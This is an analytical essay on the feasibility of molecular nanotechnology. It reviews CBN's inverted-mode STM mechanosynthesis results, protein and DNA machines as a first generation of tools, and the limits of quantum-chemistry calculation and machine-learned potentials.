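In 1990, before Drexler published *Nanosystems*, Donald Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM reported that they had used a scanning tunnelling microscope (STM) to arrange 35 xenon atoms into the letters "IBM" on a nickel surface. An STM holds a sharp metal tip less than a nanometre above a surface and applies a voltage between them. Electrons cross the gap by quantum tunnelling, and the current changes roughly tenfold when the gap changes by a tenth of a nanometre, so the instrument can detect individual atoms. To move an atom, Eigler and Schweizer lowered the tip until it attracted the atom, dragged the atom to its new place and raised the tip.

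Xenon hardly bonds to anything, and the letters stayed in place only because the metal was within a few degrees of absolute zero. A useful product needs covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons. These are typically more than ten times as strong as the attraction that held the xenon, and forming chosen ones with a mechanical push has proved much harder than moving xenon atoms.

### From sliding atoms to bonding them

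By the mid-1990s researchers could knock single hydrogen atoms off a silicon surface with electrons from the tip of a scanning tunneling microscope. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes how the bare spots react with gases, which let physicists embed phosphorus atoms in silicon almost exactly where they wanted them and build transistors around single atoms. But the gas molecules arrive pointing in random directions, and exact placement has worked for only a few elements, including phosphorus and arsenic.

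Chemists also learned to use electrons from the tip to break chosen bonds in molecules on a surface, then push the fragments together until they joined. This method makes strong carbon structures, but mostly flat ones on metal.

Mechanical force can also make and break bonds. In 2008, members of the Japanese group that had picked single silicon atoms off a surface by 2003 swapped atoms between a tip and a surface at room temperature to draw small patterns. They used an ordinary tip, and the exact arrangement of atoms at the end of such a tip is usually unknown and can change whenever the tip touches something. This matters little for taking pictures, but it is a problem for mechanosynthesis because the end of the tip is one of the reagents.

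### Ten months on diamond

Freitas and Merkle's Nanofactory Collaboration wanted to build with carbon on diamond. It had only one experimental team, led by the physicist Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. Moriarty had pushed buckyballs across silicon in the 1990s and had criticised Drexler's plans in a long public exchange with a supporter of those plans, so he was a well-qualified and sceptical tester. In 2008, a British research council gave him a five-year grant for the work.

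His team gave up on diamond after ten months and moved to silicon, which laboratories are much better at cleaning, flattening and imaging. There the team used force alone to flip pairs of surface atoms from one tilt to the other, and studied how the unknown state of the tip affected its images. Ten months of work by one team is too little to show that the proposed diamond reactions fail. But the collaboration had no other laboratory to continue the trial, and by 2023 the physicist who writes as titotal judged the diamond programme to be fairly dead. The Nanofactory Collaboration now uses the past tense for its goal, which "was to design, and ultimately to build" a working nanofactory.

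Some work on mechanosynthesis had continued inside a company well before the preprints appeared. According to a biography of the chemist Damian Allis in Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, the Canadian Bank Note Company, which prints banknotes and passports, bought a small firm in 2017 that became CBN Nano Technologies. Allis is a principal scientist there and, with Freitas and Merkle, is among the inventors listed on a 2023 patent, *Systems and Methods for Mechanosynthesis*.

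In August 2025 Allis announced a CBN preprint (a paper released before peer review) on molecules designed as tools, in Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025). Three more preprints reported using mechanosynthesis to remove hydrogen (December 2025), place carbon (May 2026) and remove silicon (June 2026). Freitas and Merkle co-wrote all three.

### A microscope turned upside down

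CBN's method, inverted-mode STM, deals with the unknown tip by swapping the roles of tip and surface. The moving probe is a blunt silicon pyramid with a flat top, which is also the building site. The sharp points are molecules standing upright on the sample below. When the probe passes over one of these molecules, the molecule serves as the tip, and the microscope images the probe's flat top.

At first, the company shaped its probes inside the microscope by pressing them into the sample and drawing them out under high voltage. Barrera and colleagues write that making a usable probe took from a few hours to a month. The company now etches pyramids about a fifth of a millimetre tall and heats them to 1,200 °C for five minutes, which leaves a clean, flat terrace tens of nanometres across. Each probe can go through this treatment at least a dozen times.

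The main tool is a small cage of carbon atoms with a germanium atom at one corner. It is a variant of adamantane, the smallest diamondoid in the chemists' sense. Three legs attach the cage to the sample. At the opposite end, the germanium holds a pair of carbon atoms capped with iodine, which keeps them from reacting too early. Some of these molecules land badly, so the operator chooses those that give a clear image.

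Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used this tool to place pairs of carbon atoms on silicon at 4 K. Their procedure runs as follows:

1. Hydrogen covers the building site and keeps it unreactive. Voltage pulses remove two hydrogen atoms on opposite sides of a trough between rows of silicon atoms, leaving two silicon atoms ready to bond.
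2. Away from the site, a higher voltage strips the iodine from a tool. The tool's image of the surface changes, which confirms that the iodine has gone.
3. The operator centres the tool under the two bare silicon atoms and sets the voltage to zero, so that no current can drive the reaction.
4. The chip approaches the tool and retracts, going 0.05 nanometres further each time. The microscope takes a new image after every attempt.
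5. Once the gap is small enough, the outer carbon atom bonds to one of the silicon atoms. As the chip retracts, the bond between germanium and carbon breaks. The carbon pair stays on the chip and tips over the trough, where its free end bonds to the second silicon atom.
6. The chip moves to a fresh tool, which images the result and can deliver the next pair.

The microscope can't watch the fifth step happen. Cowie and colleagues reconstruct it from simulations and from the images taken before and after.

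There is a strong case that force drives these reactions. For hydrogen removal, the simpler reaction, Barrera and colleagues calculate an energy barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts when the tool is some way off, which falls to zero as it comes closer. At 4 K, 1.2 electronvolts is more than three thousand times kT, so heat would almost never carry an atom over the barrier. The voltage was also zero, which leaves the approach of the chip as the only plausible cause.

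### Hydrogen, carbon and silicon

In the December experiments, the tool removed hydrogen atoms more reliably than it hit the intended ones. It removed a single atom in 27 of 28 trials, but only 20 of those 27 were the intended atoms. In the other trial the tool broke, and the next approach went too deep and stripped hydrogen from a wide area. When Barrera and colleagues then tried to remove a second atom beside the first, they succeeded in all 24 trials and hit the intended atom in 21. If those rates hold, both atoms will be the intended ones about 62% of the time.

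The carbon experiments used voltage pulses to prepare the site and counted a trial as successful only if it produced the intended structure. Cowie and colleagues built two short carbon chains side by side in four steps:

| Step | Successes | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a first carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89–96% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91–99% |
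| Add a pair to one of them, making a four-atom chain | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81–97% |
| Add a pair to the other, making a second chain | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68–93% |

Each rate counts only trials in which the structure needed for that step was already in place, so the table doesn't show how often a complete run succeeds. If success at one step doesn't affect the next, multiplying the four rates gives about 70% for a complete run.

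The last step has the lowest rate, but the intervals overlap, so the drop could be due to chance. Crowding is still a plausible cause. The last step is also the only one that repeatedly gave the same wrong carbon product. Cowie and colleagues suggest that the new pair sometimes bonds to the neighbouring finished chain, or that the lengthened chain joins its neighbour before it settles on the silicon.

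The team also placed nine carbon pairs, 18 atoms in all, in the shape of an X. The pairs stayed intact for days to weeks at 4 K. Nobody had reported the four-atom chain on silicon before. Making it required a carbon-carbon bond, which any larger carbon structure would also need.

On bare silicon, the same tool was much less predictable. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* that it left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 trials (54%). In many of the others, it pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead. Preparing the surface, as in the carbon experiments, is one way to control the outcome.

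Changing the tool also clearly made the results more consistent. Blue and colleagues replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which holds the carbon pair more tightly, and shortened the legs. The new tool pulled out a silicon atom in all 63 trials at 4 K and all 100 trials at 77 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. They used it to remove about ten silicon atoms in an L-shaped pattern. A perfect score in 100 trials is still compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 4%.

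Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an article in a newsletter about cryonics (the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival), concludes that for these reactions Smalley's "sticky fingers" problem was one of design, not a fundamental barrier. The newsletter has a stake in the answer, since cryonics depends on future repair technology. But its conclusion is fair, because the tools carried carbon to a chosen place and released it without extra fingers to hold the surrounding atoms.

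### Who has checked the results

Nearly all the evidence comes from one company. Everyone who wrote the silicon preprint works or has worked for CBN, which has filed patents on the work and wants to commercialise it. Blue and colleagues say the data are not public because they are part of the company's intellectual property, although academics may request some. The Canadian government paid for part of the research.

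In the summary of a 2026 talk, *Enabling Atomically Precise Fabrication Through Inverted Mode STM*, CBN's Thanabalasingam (2026) described the group's earlier hydrogen preprint as submitted for peer review. Blue, Ahmed and colleagues, also at CBN, said the same of both 2025 preprints in the summary of another 2026 talk, *Mechanosynthetic, atom-by-atom fabrication based on inverted-mode scanning tunneling microscopy and molecular tools*. In July 2026, Hackaday's *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode STM* (2026) still described the carbon study as pre-publication. As of early October, none of the three mechanosynthesis preprints appears to have been published in a journal or replicated by an outside laboratory.

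Outside laboratories most need to check whether the features in the images are carbon pairs. An STM records how easily electrons flow, which isn't enough to identify a bright or dark patch as carbon. Cowie and colleagues identify the pairs by comparing the images with simulated ones, ruling out known surface defects and tracking changes in the tool. They also cite a separate experiment that produced the same feature on silicon without any tool. In *Electron-Induced Formation of C2 on Si(100) from Acetylene and Ethylene*, MacLean, Savoie and colleagues (2026) used electrons to strip hydrogen from small gas molecules that had settled on the surface. The agreement between the two methods makes a mistaken identification less likely, but both experiments come from CBN.

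Allis called the hydrogen result "the first big/very small step" in Somewhereville's *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2026). His biography goes much further, claiming that the 2026 results resolved a feasibility debate more than thirty years old. If the results hold up, they show that a positioned tool can make and break chosen covalent bonds, at least for a handful of reactions on silicon. The larger part of that debate was always whether a nanofactory is feasible, and that remains open.

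### From eighteen atoms to a billion

These experiments are still far from making a device. Suppose every step has to succeed, each succeeds independently, and failures can't be repaired. At 93% a step, the chance that 100 steps all succeed is 0.93¹⁰⁰, or about 0.07%. The table below gives the chance for other success rates, and for the 700 carbon pairs needed for the customer's two-nanometre diamond block.

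| Success rate per step | 100 steps all succeed | 700 steps all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | 0.07% | 1 in 10²² |
| 99% | 37% | 0.09% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 50% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 93% |

Error correction would make long sequences much more likely to succeed. If operators could find and undo nine failures in ten, a 93% success rate per step would effectively rise to 99.3%, and a sequence of 100 steps would succeed about half the time. Inverted-mode STM suits this approach because a fresh tool can inspect the site after every step.

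So far the repairs are rudimentary. Blue and Morin's team found a stray silicon atom left on the surface by one operation and removed it with another tool. Barrera and colleagues could shift a misplaced reactive spot to the neighbouring atom. The carbon success rates include no repairs. Allis's biography lists carbon among the elements that CBN has removed from a surface, so removing a misplaced pair may be possible. The company would still have to show that it can do this without damaging the surrounding structure.

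The gap in speed is even larger. The carbon preprint gives no building rate, but one pair of atoms a minute is probably a generous assumption, since the microscope takes a new image after every approach. At that rate, a device of a billion atoms would take 500 million minutes, or about 950 years. In diamond, that many atoms would form a cube only 180 nanometres on a side, smaller than most bacteria. A single arm working at Drexler's figure of a million operations a second, with one atom per operation, would build the device in 17 minutes.

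Automation could shorten each step. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) describes an AI system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that can manipulate single molecules. But a faster system would still use one tool at a time. A million tools working in parallel at the assumed rate would cut the 950 years to about eight hours.

Operating many tools at once is harder than making many copies of the chip. Barrera and colleagues made an array of silicon points about four micrometres apart to check their heat treatment. Their chips and samples usually sit within about one degree of parallel. At a tilt of one degree, neighbouring points would differ in height by 70 nanometres, while the procedure moves the chip in steps of 0.05 nanometres. Each point would need its own fine height control, or the whole array would need far better alignment.

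Each tool also delivers only one pair of carbon atoms before it is spent, so a billion-atom device would use up at least 500 million tools. For an eighteen-atom structure, CBN can keep moving to fresh molecules, but a factory would have to reload its tools, which Biostasis lists among the steps nobody has yet demonstrated.

All this work takes place in a vacuum and in extreme cold. Silicon removal works at 77 K, while the carbon results are all from 4 K. By the spring formula, thermal motion at 77 K is about 4.4 times as large as at 4 K. Stray atoms also move more easily over a warmer surface. The finished product might still work at room temperature, just as computer chips work outside the vacuum chambers where they are made.

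Keeping a factory that cold, though, would take a lot of power. If it gave off 800 watts, as in the earlier estimate, even a perfect refrigerator would need about 59,000 watts to remove that heat at 4 K, but only about 2,300 watts at 77 K. This makes the silicon result at the higher temperature more significant than it first appears.

Finally, CBN has not yet made a solid part. The longest piece of carbon in its carbon study is a chain of four atoms lying across a trough, although Hackaday describes the study as a demonstration of three-dimensional structures. Each carbon atom in the chain bonds to two neighbours, whereas an atom inside a diamond bonds to four. To build upwards, CBN would need reactions that make branches and rings. It would then need a way to detach the finished part from the chip. According to Biostasis, conference abstracts suggest that the company will next work with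 carbon pairs that carry one or two hydrogen atoms. A pair with hydrogen at only one end is asymmetric, so the tool will have to control its orientation as well as its position.

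## Proteins and DNA as a first generation of molecular machines

The second proposed path to molecular nanotechnology uses proteins and DNA as a first generation of machines, which would then build stiffer ones. The microscope route starts with stiff, well-controlled tools, but nobody knows how to run millions of them at once. By contrast, a litre of bacteria can produce more than a million billion copies of a protein overnight, and the copies fold and join up without anyone positioning them. But proteins and DNA are soft, and nearly all of them work in water.

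### Drexler's first plan

The idea of building machines from proteins is older than the diamond factory. Drexler (1981), in *Molecular engineering*, presented protein design as a way around the limits of chipmaking, which handles atoms in bulk. He matched the parts of a workshop to things already found in cells. Collagen serves as cable, the rotating base of a bacterium's tail as a motor, an enzyme's binding site as a clamp, and the genetic system as the program store. New parts could assemble themselves because matching surfaces attract each other. The ribosome has more than fifty proteins, which come together this way in a test tube.

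In 1981 chemists could not predict how even a natural protein folds, which was an obvious objection to designing new ones. Drexler replied that design is easier than prediction because a designer can choose sequences that fold predictably. Natural proteins accumulate mutations until they are only just stable enough to work, which makes their shapes hard to predict. With twenty amino acids to choose from at each position, a chain of 1,000 has about 10¹³⁰⁰ possible sequences. Even if only one in 10⁷⁰⁰ folded predictably, 10⁶⁰⁰ would remain.

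That count suggests that good designs exist but gives no method for finding them. Still, chemists soon designed a small protein, alpha-4, from scratch, before anyone had solved the prediction problem. In a 1988 note on his paper, Drexler reported that alpha-4's fold was stable by 22 kilocalories per mole, compared with 4 to 9 for typical natural proteins of similar size.

In Drexler's plan, protein machines would use ordinary organic reactions to build a second generation of machines from compact solids bonded in three dimensions. These machines would not need water, so they could work in a vacuum and use more reactive tools. Drexler thought that anyone who rejected the plan had to believe one of three claims: that protein design would stay infeasible, that complex machines can't be made of proteins, or that protein machines can't build the second generation. Chemists have since disproved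 the first, and living cells are good evidence against the second, but the third is still unsettled.

Drexler still preferred this route in his book *Radical Abundance* (2013), which, according to a review in The Space Review, proposes a way to develop a roadmap for atomically precise manufacturing. Open Philanthropy found that even his critic Richard Jones considered soft materials the more promising start, as did the neurotechnologist Adam Marblestone. Moriarty, who had led the Nottingham experiments, was more enthusiastic about scanning probes.

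### Yudkowsky's mail-order scenario

In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) described a superintelligence that works out how proteins fold, has proteins made to order, and uses them to reach full molecular nanotechnology within days. He meant to illustrate how little a fast mind might have to wait for the physical world. The scenario has six steps.

| Step | State in October 2026 |
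|---|---|
| Predict how a protein folds | Largely achieved for single proteins since 2020 |
| Design new proteins that fold as intended | Achieved for many shapes, with laboratory tests to find the failures |
| Have the proteins made to order | A routine commercial service, as it already was in 2008 |
| Get them to form a machine that builds to instructions | Not achieved for general construction; natural ribosomes do it, but make only proteins |
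| Use that machine to build stiffer ones from other materials | Not achieved |
| Repeat until there is a nanofactory | Not achieved |

People and specialised AI programs have completed the first half of the list, but not the second. This shows that protein folding was not the main obstacle to building an assembler. It doesn't refute the scenario, because Yudkowsky's AI would also apply its superhuman ability to the later steps.

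### What followed AlphaFold

AlphaFold, a program from the AI company DeepMind, won the 2020 round of a contest in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Its median score was 92.4 out of 100, and the organisers regard a score of about 90 as comparable to an experimental result. It had learned from known structures and from families of related sequences, which are useful because two positions that tend to mutate together across species probably touch in the folded chain. The output is a mostly static shape, so a designer can't tell from it how the protein will move or how fast it will catalyse a reaction.

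Few people expected such fast progress. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Richard Jones on September 30, 2014* (2014), Jones considered DNA increasingly workable but proteins still out of reach, and suggested RNA as an intermediate step. Drexler writes in a recent essay, *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, that the old obstacle to protein design "has melted away".

Most protein design now happens in stages. One program generates a backbone around the site the designer wants, a second picks amino acids to fit it, and a structure predictor checks whether the chain would fold as planned. Structure prediction has become one of designers' most useful tools, though Drexler thought they could manage without it.

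Designers have had the most success with binders, proteins that stick to a chosen target. Around 2022, a typical project tested thousands of designs per target, and fewer than 1% worked. In *BindCraft* (2025), Martin Pacesa and colleagues reported that 10% to 100% of their designs bound, depending on the target.

Enzymes are harder to design because they must hold several chemical groups in the right places during a reaction. David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington designed enzymes that use a zinc atom to split molecules with water. *Computational design of metallohydrolases* (2026) reports two rounds of 96 designs each. One enzyme from the first round and three from the second were highly active, about 2% of the 192 designs. The fastest handled about 1.5 molecules a second, while a typical natural enzyme handles about ten.

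Sarel Fleishman's group at the Weizmann Institute in Israel did better on the Kemp elimination, a standard test reaction in enzyme design. The best enzyme in *Complete computational design of high-efficiency Kemp elimination enzymes* (2025) converted 30 molecules a second and was developed without the usual rounds of random mutation and screening.

A laboratory can work with a 2% success rate if it can test parts separately. Testing about 150 designs for a part would give a 95% chance that at least one works. A machine with fifty different parts, about as many as the proteins in a ribosome, would need 7,500 tests. A large laboratory could manage this, although parts that work alone may still fail together. A machine built from one untested design for each part would almost certainly fail.

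Computed success rates look much better than measured ones. *Scaling Atomistic Protein Binder Design with Generative Pretraining and Test-Time Compute* (2026) reports that a new model solved all 41 tasks in an enzyme-design benchmark, compared with 30 for RFdiffusion2, the program behind the zinc enzymes. But the model had a hundred attempts at each task, and a "success" meant passing computer checks. Similarly, *HyInv Technical Report* (2026) calls a design "foldable" when its predicted structure closely matches the intended one, and none of the report's measures comes from an experiment. Whether such scores identify enzymes that catalyse anything is itself a research question, posed in the title of *Do in-silico metrics filter designed enzymes for catalysis?* (2026).

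An assembler would also need reactions that no living thing performs. Chemists have obtained some of these by evolving natural enzymes in the laboratory. In 2016, for example, Frances Arnold's group at Caltech produced an enzyme that bonds carbon to silicon. But this method needs a starting protein that already has a little of the desired activity. Designing an enzyme from scratch for a reaction unknown in nature "remains largely unrealized", according to *General Multimodal Protein Design Enables DNA-Encoding of Chemistry* (2026), which introduces a program that generates a protein's sequence and structure together.

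Designed machines with moving parts are simpler than the best designed enzymes. In 2022 Baker's laboratory made protein axles that sit inside protein rings. Images showed the parts in several orientations, as the designers intended, but no motor drove them in one direction. In the same year Hendrik Dietz's group in Munich built a rotary motor using DNA origami, in which short strands fold a long one into a planned shape. An alternating electric field drove the motor at up to 250 turns a minute.

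The nearest thing to a programmable DNA factory dates from 2010, when Ned Seeman's group at New York University built a DNA "walker" that moved past three stations. The operators could set each station to deliver a gold particle or not, which gave eight possible products. But each building block contained thousands of atoms, and the operators had to add fresh DNA strands for every step. No designed protein or DNA machine has yet built a stiff covalent part by following a program.

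### How steadily a soft machine can hold a tool

Drexler wrote in 1981 that thermal vibrations in typical molecular structures are a modest fraction of the distance between atoms, so molecular machines could position tools with atomic precision. Whether this holds for a protein machine depends largely on its shape. As a material, folded protein has a stretching stiffness of a few gigapascals, compared with about 1,000 for diamond. The table applies the earlier spring formula to simple beams fixed at one end, at room temperature, assuming a stiffness of 3 gigapascals for protein.

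| Holder | Stiffness at the tip (newtons per metre) | Typical displacement (nm) |
|---|---|---|
| Protein arm, 20 nm long and 4 nm wide | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| Protein block, 10 nm long and 10 nm wide | 4 | 0.03 |
| Diamond arm, 20 nm long and 4 nm wide | 8 | 0.02 |

The slender protein arm is useless for choosing between diamond sites 0.252 nanometres apart. The stubby block appears nearly as good as the diamond arm, but only if protein is treated as a uniform solid, which it isn't. Even in the well-ordered parts of a protein crystal, atoms typically stray by about 0.05 nanometres in any one direction. A tool with that much jitter would be closer to a given neighbouring site than to its target about 0.6% of the time. Such a holder might do for early experiments if its results were checked, but it falls far short of Drexler's standards.

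DNA has a similar problem. Jonas Funke and Dietz tested a hinged DNA device in *Placing molecules with Bohr radius resolution using DNA origami* (2016). They adjusted the average distance between two molecules in steps as small as 0.04 nanometres, about a quarter of the length of a carbon-carbon bond. But the distance fluctuated by about half a nanometre either way, so the device controlled it much less precisely at any given moment than on average.

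Enzymes get around this by gripping the molecule they work on. When a pocket closes around its target, only the few atoms between the gripping surface and the reacting group need to stay aligned, and the rest of the protein can flex. A designed tool could do the same if the workpiece had a distinctive shape to grip, but a flat crystal face with thousands of identical sites has none. Soft machines are therefore better suited to joining distinctively shaped blocks than to adding atoms to a smooth diamond surface.

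Sceptics also ask why anybody would attach a reactive tool to a wobbling protein when a microscope can hold it more steadily. The best answer is that a chemist can make enormous numbers of identical protein machines in a flask. Slow or unreliable machines may still be useful if there are a billion of them and the faulty products can be removed.

### From wet parts to dry ones

A more basic difficulty is that protein machines usually work in water, which could disable one of the standard tools for making diamond. The hydrogen-removing tool described earlier has a bare carbon atom at its tip, which binds hydrogen about 0.6 electronvolts more strongly than a water molecule does. The tool could therefore take a hydrogen atom from the water and be used up before it reached the workpiece.

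Jones made this general objection in a blog post, *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*. He argued that going from soft machines to diamond ones means moving between two incompatible environments and styles of design, and wrote, "I simply don't see how it could happen". He added that it was hard to judge whether the transition was possible without a concrete proposal. In his 2014 conversation with GiveWell, he still found it "completely unclear" how people would make the transition, but thought that no specific technical argument ruled it out.

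The two environments overlap a little more than Jones's objection suggests, because some enzymes need very little water. In 1984 Aleksey Zaks and Alexander Klibanov showed that a dried digestive enzyme could survive for hours in an organic liquid at 100 °C and still catalyse reactions. But the enzyme had folded in water before they dried it, and the reactions it catalysed were ordinary enzyme chemistry.

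Drexler's answer, outlined in his exchange with Smalley, *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003), is to make the change in several steps. People would first use self-assembly, perhaps helped by scanning probes, to make machines that work in solution. These would give chemists limited control over where reactions happen, which they would use to build machines with more control. Each generation would only need to build a somewhat stiffer one that could tolerate somewhat drier conditions, so no single step would have to go from water-based proteins to diamond.

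For the early steps, the ideal material would be stiff, form by gentle reactions in water, and keep its shape after drying. One candidate is the spiroligomer, a synthetic chain in which two bonds join each unit to the next. The paired bonds hold neighbouring units at a fixed angle, whereas units in a protein chain can swivel around single bonds. Works in Progress' *Nanotechnology's spring* (2022) describes a proposal, supported by Marblestone, for a molecular 3D printer with a DNA frame and moving parts that would lay down spiroligomers as bricks. The bricks' distinctive shapes would suit a soft machine. Chemists can already make the bricks, but nobody has built the printer.

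A reader of Jones's post suggested another candidate, silsesquioxanes, which are cube-shaped molecules of silicon and oxygen with organic groups at the corners. They would give a machine stiff building blocks with several attachment points. The reader reported that the nanotechnology researchers Chris Phoenix and Tihamer Toth-Fejel were working on a system to assemble them.

Both proposals make the gap look easier to cross, because they replace one leap with steps that chemists can test. However, they cover only the first steps, and nobody has shown that a machine made of spiroligomers or silicon cubes could build the next generation. Drexler writes in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* that the chain of developments "remains long" and includes several more generations of materials and devices. He expects design to be the bottleneck again and AI to set the pace.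 That seems too confident for the later generations, because protein designers could learn from many structures already known to work in cells, and nobody has comparable examples of stiff molecular machines.

Researchers could also stay with soft machines. Jones told GiveWell that if he were setting the field's priorities for the next fifty years, he would probably concentrate on soft devices that intervene precisely in living cells. An advanced soft factory might make medicines, plastics, minerals and electronic parts, and copy itself as bacteria do. It could satisfy the argument's first premise without ever making diamond gears. But Jones thinks such technology is unlikely to outperform living things at their own tasks, and he doubts that even advanced nanotechnology could make most of the structures that physics allows. If he is right, a soft factory would be a powerful extension of biotechnology,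 but it would make a much narrower range of products than Drexler expects from a nanofactory.

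## How far calculation can replace experiment

The microscope and protein routes both depend on reactions and parts that nobody has yet made to work. The third premise of the case for early molecular nanotechnology is that these obstacles are mainly intellectual. If so, a superintelligence could calculate which tools and reactions will work, and would need a laboratory mainly to build the result. Otherwise, even a brilliant designer would have to rely on trial and error.

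### What a better reasoner could learn from little data

Yudkowsky argued for the premise in *That Alien Message*, a story from May 2008. In the story, a civilisation where Einsteins are common receives a slow signal from outside its universe and has years to think about each fragment. It recognises the signal as a moving picture and works out the physics of the senders' world. A summary on LessWrong, *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message*, gives the moral that Einstein used evidence more efficiently than other physicists, but still very inefficiently in an absolute sense.

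Yudkowsky makes the much bolder claim that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have general relativity (Einstein's theory of gravity) "under direct consideration" by the third frame. *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, an essay by a computational physicist, discusses this claim.

At thirty frames a second, an apple dropped at the first frame of the video has fallen about two centimetres by the third. Near the Earth's surface, relativity changes that distance by less than one part in a billion, or roughly 0.01 nanometres, which is much less than the width of an atom. Each pixel of the webcam covers perhaps a millimetre, so no viewer, however clever, could find evidence in those frames that favours Einstein's theory over Newton's.

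Yudkowsky claimed only that general relativity would be one of the hypotheses, and a mind that explores mathematics could think of it without a camera. But that mind would still need grounds to believe it. The same problem arises in chemistry, where it is usually possible to list the products a reaction might have, but a designer needs to know which of them will form.

An AI designing nanotechnology would start with more than a century of published chemistry and knowledge of the underlying laws, which is far more than three frames of video. The physicist Paul Dirac remarked in 1929 that the laws underlying all of chemistry were completely known. A commenter under *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* adds that people depend on constant testing partly because they make so many mistakes in reasoning. A mind that made very few could go much further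 between tests, and could combine many weak clues into strong evidence. This is the strongest version of the premise, and it does not depend on the apple example.

In another reply under the same essay, a commenter who is evidently Yudkowsky recalls being told in 2008 that even a superintelligence could not solve protein folding. He had claimed only that it could do so for proteins chosen to be predictable, but AlphaFold, which is not a superintelligence, later predicted the structures of natural proteins. He argues that the same kind of doubt would have ruled out AlphaFold.

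AlphaFold shows that a problem isn't necessarily hopeless just because its equations look intractable. But it got around the equations by learning from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over half a century. By comparison, CBN's three preprints on mechanosynthesis report success rates from about 760 trials, all on silicon and covering only a few kinds of reaction.

### Why known equations can be too costly to solve

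Dirac added in the same passage that applying the laws exactly leads to equations much too complicated to solve. Electrons repel one another, so a chemist can't work out where one will be without considering all the others.

An exact calculation has to include every way of distributing the electrons among the available orbitals, the states that electrons can occupy in a molecule. Ten electrons in ten orbitals have 63,504 arrangements, twenty in twenty have 34 billion, and a hundred in a hundred have about 10⁵⁸. The largest calculations of this kind so far cover about two dozen electrons. A single adamantane cage, the core of CBN's tools, has 56 electrons in its bonds.

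Chemists therefore use approximations. The usual high-accuracy method, coupled cluster, first treats each electron as responding to the average effect of the others, then corrects for pairs and triples of electrons avoiding one another. The computation needed for its standard form grows as about the seventh power of the system's size.

Density functional theory, the standard approximate method for molecules and solids, needs much less computation. It calculates the density of electrons at each point in space instead of tracking all the electrons together, and the work grows as about the third power of the system's size. In principle it could give exact energies, but nobody knows the exact formula for one part of the energy, so chemists choose from hundreds of approximations, called functionals.

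The table shows how much more computation a larger system takes, and how much larger the system could be with a million times more computing power. It also includes machine-learned potentials, programs trained to imitate the results of quantum calculations.

| Method | Work for twice the size | Work for ten times the size | What a million times more computing buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solution, starting from ten electrons in ten orbitals | 500,000 times as much | 10⁵³ times as much | Ten more electrons |
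| Coupled cluster (seventh power) | 128 times | 10 million times | A system 7 times as large |
| Density functional theory (third power) | 8 times | 1,000 times | A system 100 times as large |
| Machine-learned potential (roughly proportional) | Twice | 10 times | A system a million times as large |

If a calculation takes an hour, the same calculation on a system ten times larger takes about six weeks with density functional theory and about 1,100 years with coupled cluster. Faster computers alone therefore do little to extend the most accurate methods to larger systems.

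Better algorithms can do more. Electrons that are far apart hardly affect each other, and by neglecting distant pairs, chemists have made the computation needed for coupled cluster grow almost in proportion to molecule size for many ordinary molecules. Another commenter under the essay on nanobots expects a superintelligence to make a long series of such improvements quickly. A large quantum computer might also avoid much of the exponential growth in computation. According to the essay, this is possible but unlikely to save many experiments.

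*Contra EY*, an essay disputing Yudkowsky's scenario, questions whether anyone can simulate such systems efficiently. It notes that some of the problems may belong to a class for which computer scientists know no fast method and suspect that none exists. This objection is weaker than it seems, because such results are about the hardest cases, which a designer is free to avoid.

The shortcuts are least reliable for some of the calculations that mechanosynthesis needs. The electrons in a half-broken bond are not in one definite arrangement, so a method that starts from a single arrangement can give badly wrong results. Several of these designs carry carbon atoms in pairs, and a free pair is a textbook example of a molecule that such methods handle poorly.

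Simulating the motion of atoms takes even more computing time, because the simulation has to advance in steps of about a millionth of a nanosecond. One operation at Drexler's pace lasts a microsecond, or a billion steps, which would take 1,900 years to simulate at a minute per step. Chemists usually calculate energies at selected points along a reaction's path instead, but this requires knowing the path.

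### What machine learning has changed

Machine learning has made these calculations much faster. In May 2025, Meta, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and their partners released Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25), a collection of more than 100 million density functional calculations. It covers 83 elements and systems of up to 350 atoms, and took about six billion processor-hours to produce. Meta then trained a family of potentials called UMA on OMol25 and other collections, which together contain about half a billion structures, including crystals and surfaces.

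Berkeley Lab says that potentials trained on such data can be about 10,000 times faster than density functional theory. At that speed, the simulation that needed 1,900 years would take about ten weeks. A designer could also screen far more candidate tools than chemists would have time to consider.

But a potential trained on density functional results reproduces their errors, and it can make new ones when applied to structures unlike those in its training data. Bowen Deng and colleagues (2025) tested three earlier general-purpose potentials in *Systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials*. All three tended to underestimate energies and forces at surfaces, around defects and in strained structures, because they were trained mostly on atoms near their resting positions.

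When a tool reacts with a surface, the atoms involved form a strained structure, so an error of this kind could make a bond look easier to break than it is. UMA was trained on a much wider range of structures and may do better. But the first models trained on OMol25 had larger errors when a molecule's charge or number of unpaired electrons changed, and the reactive end of a mechanosynthetic tool typically has an unpaired electron.

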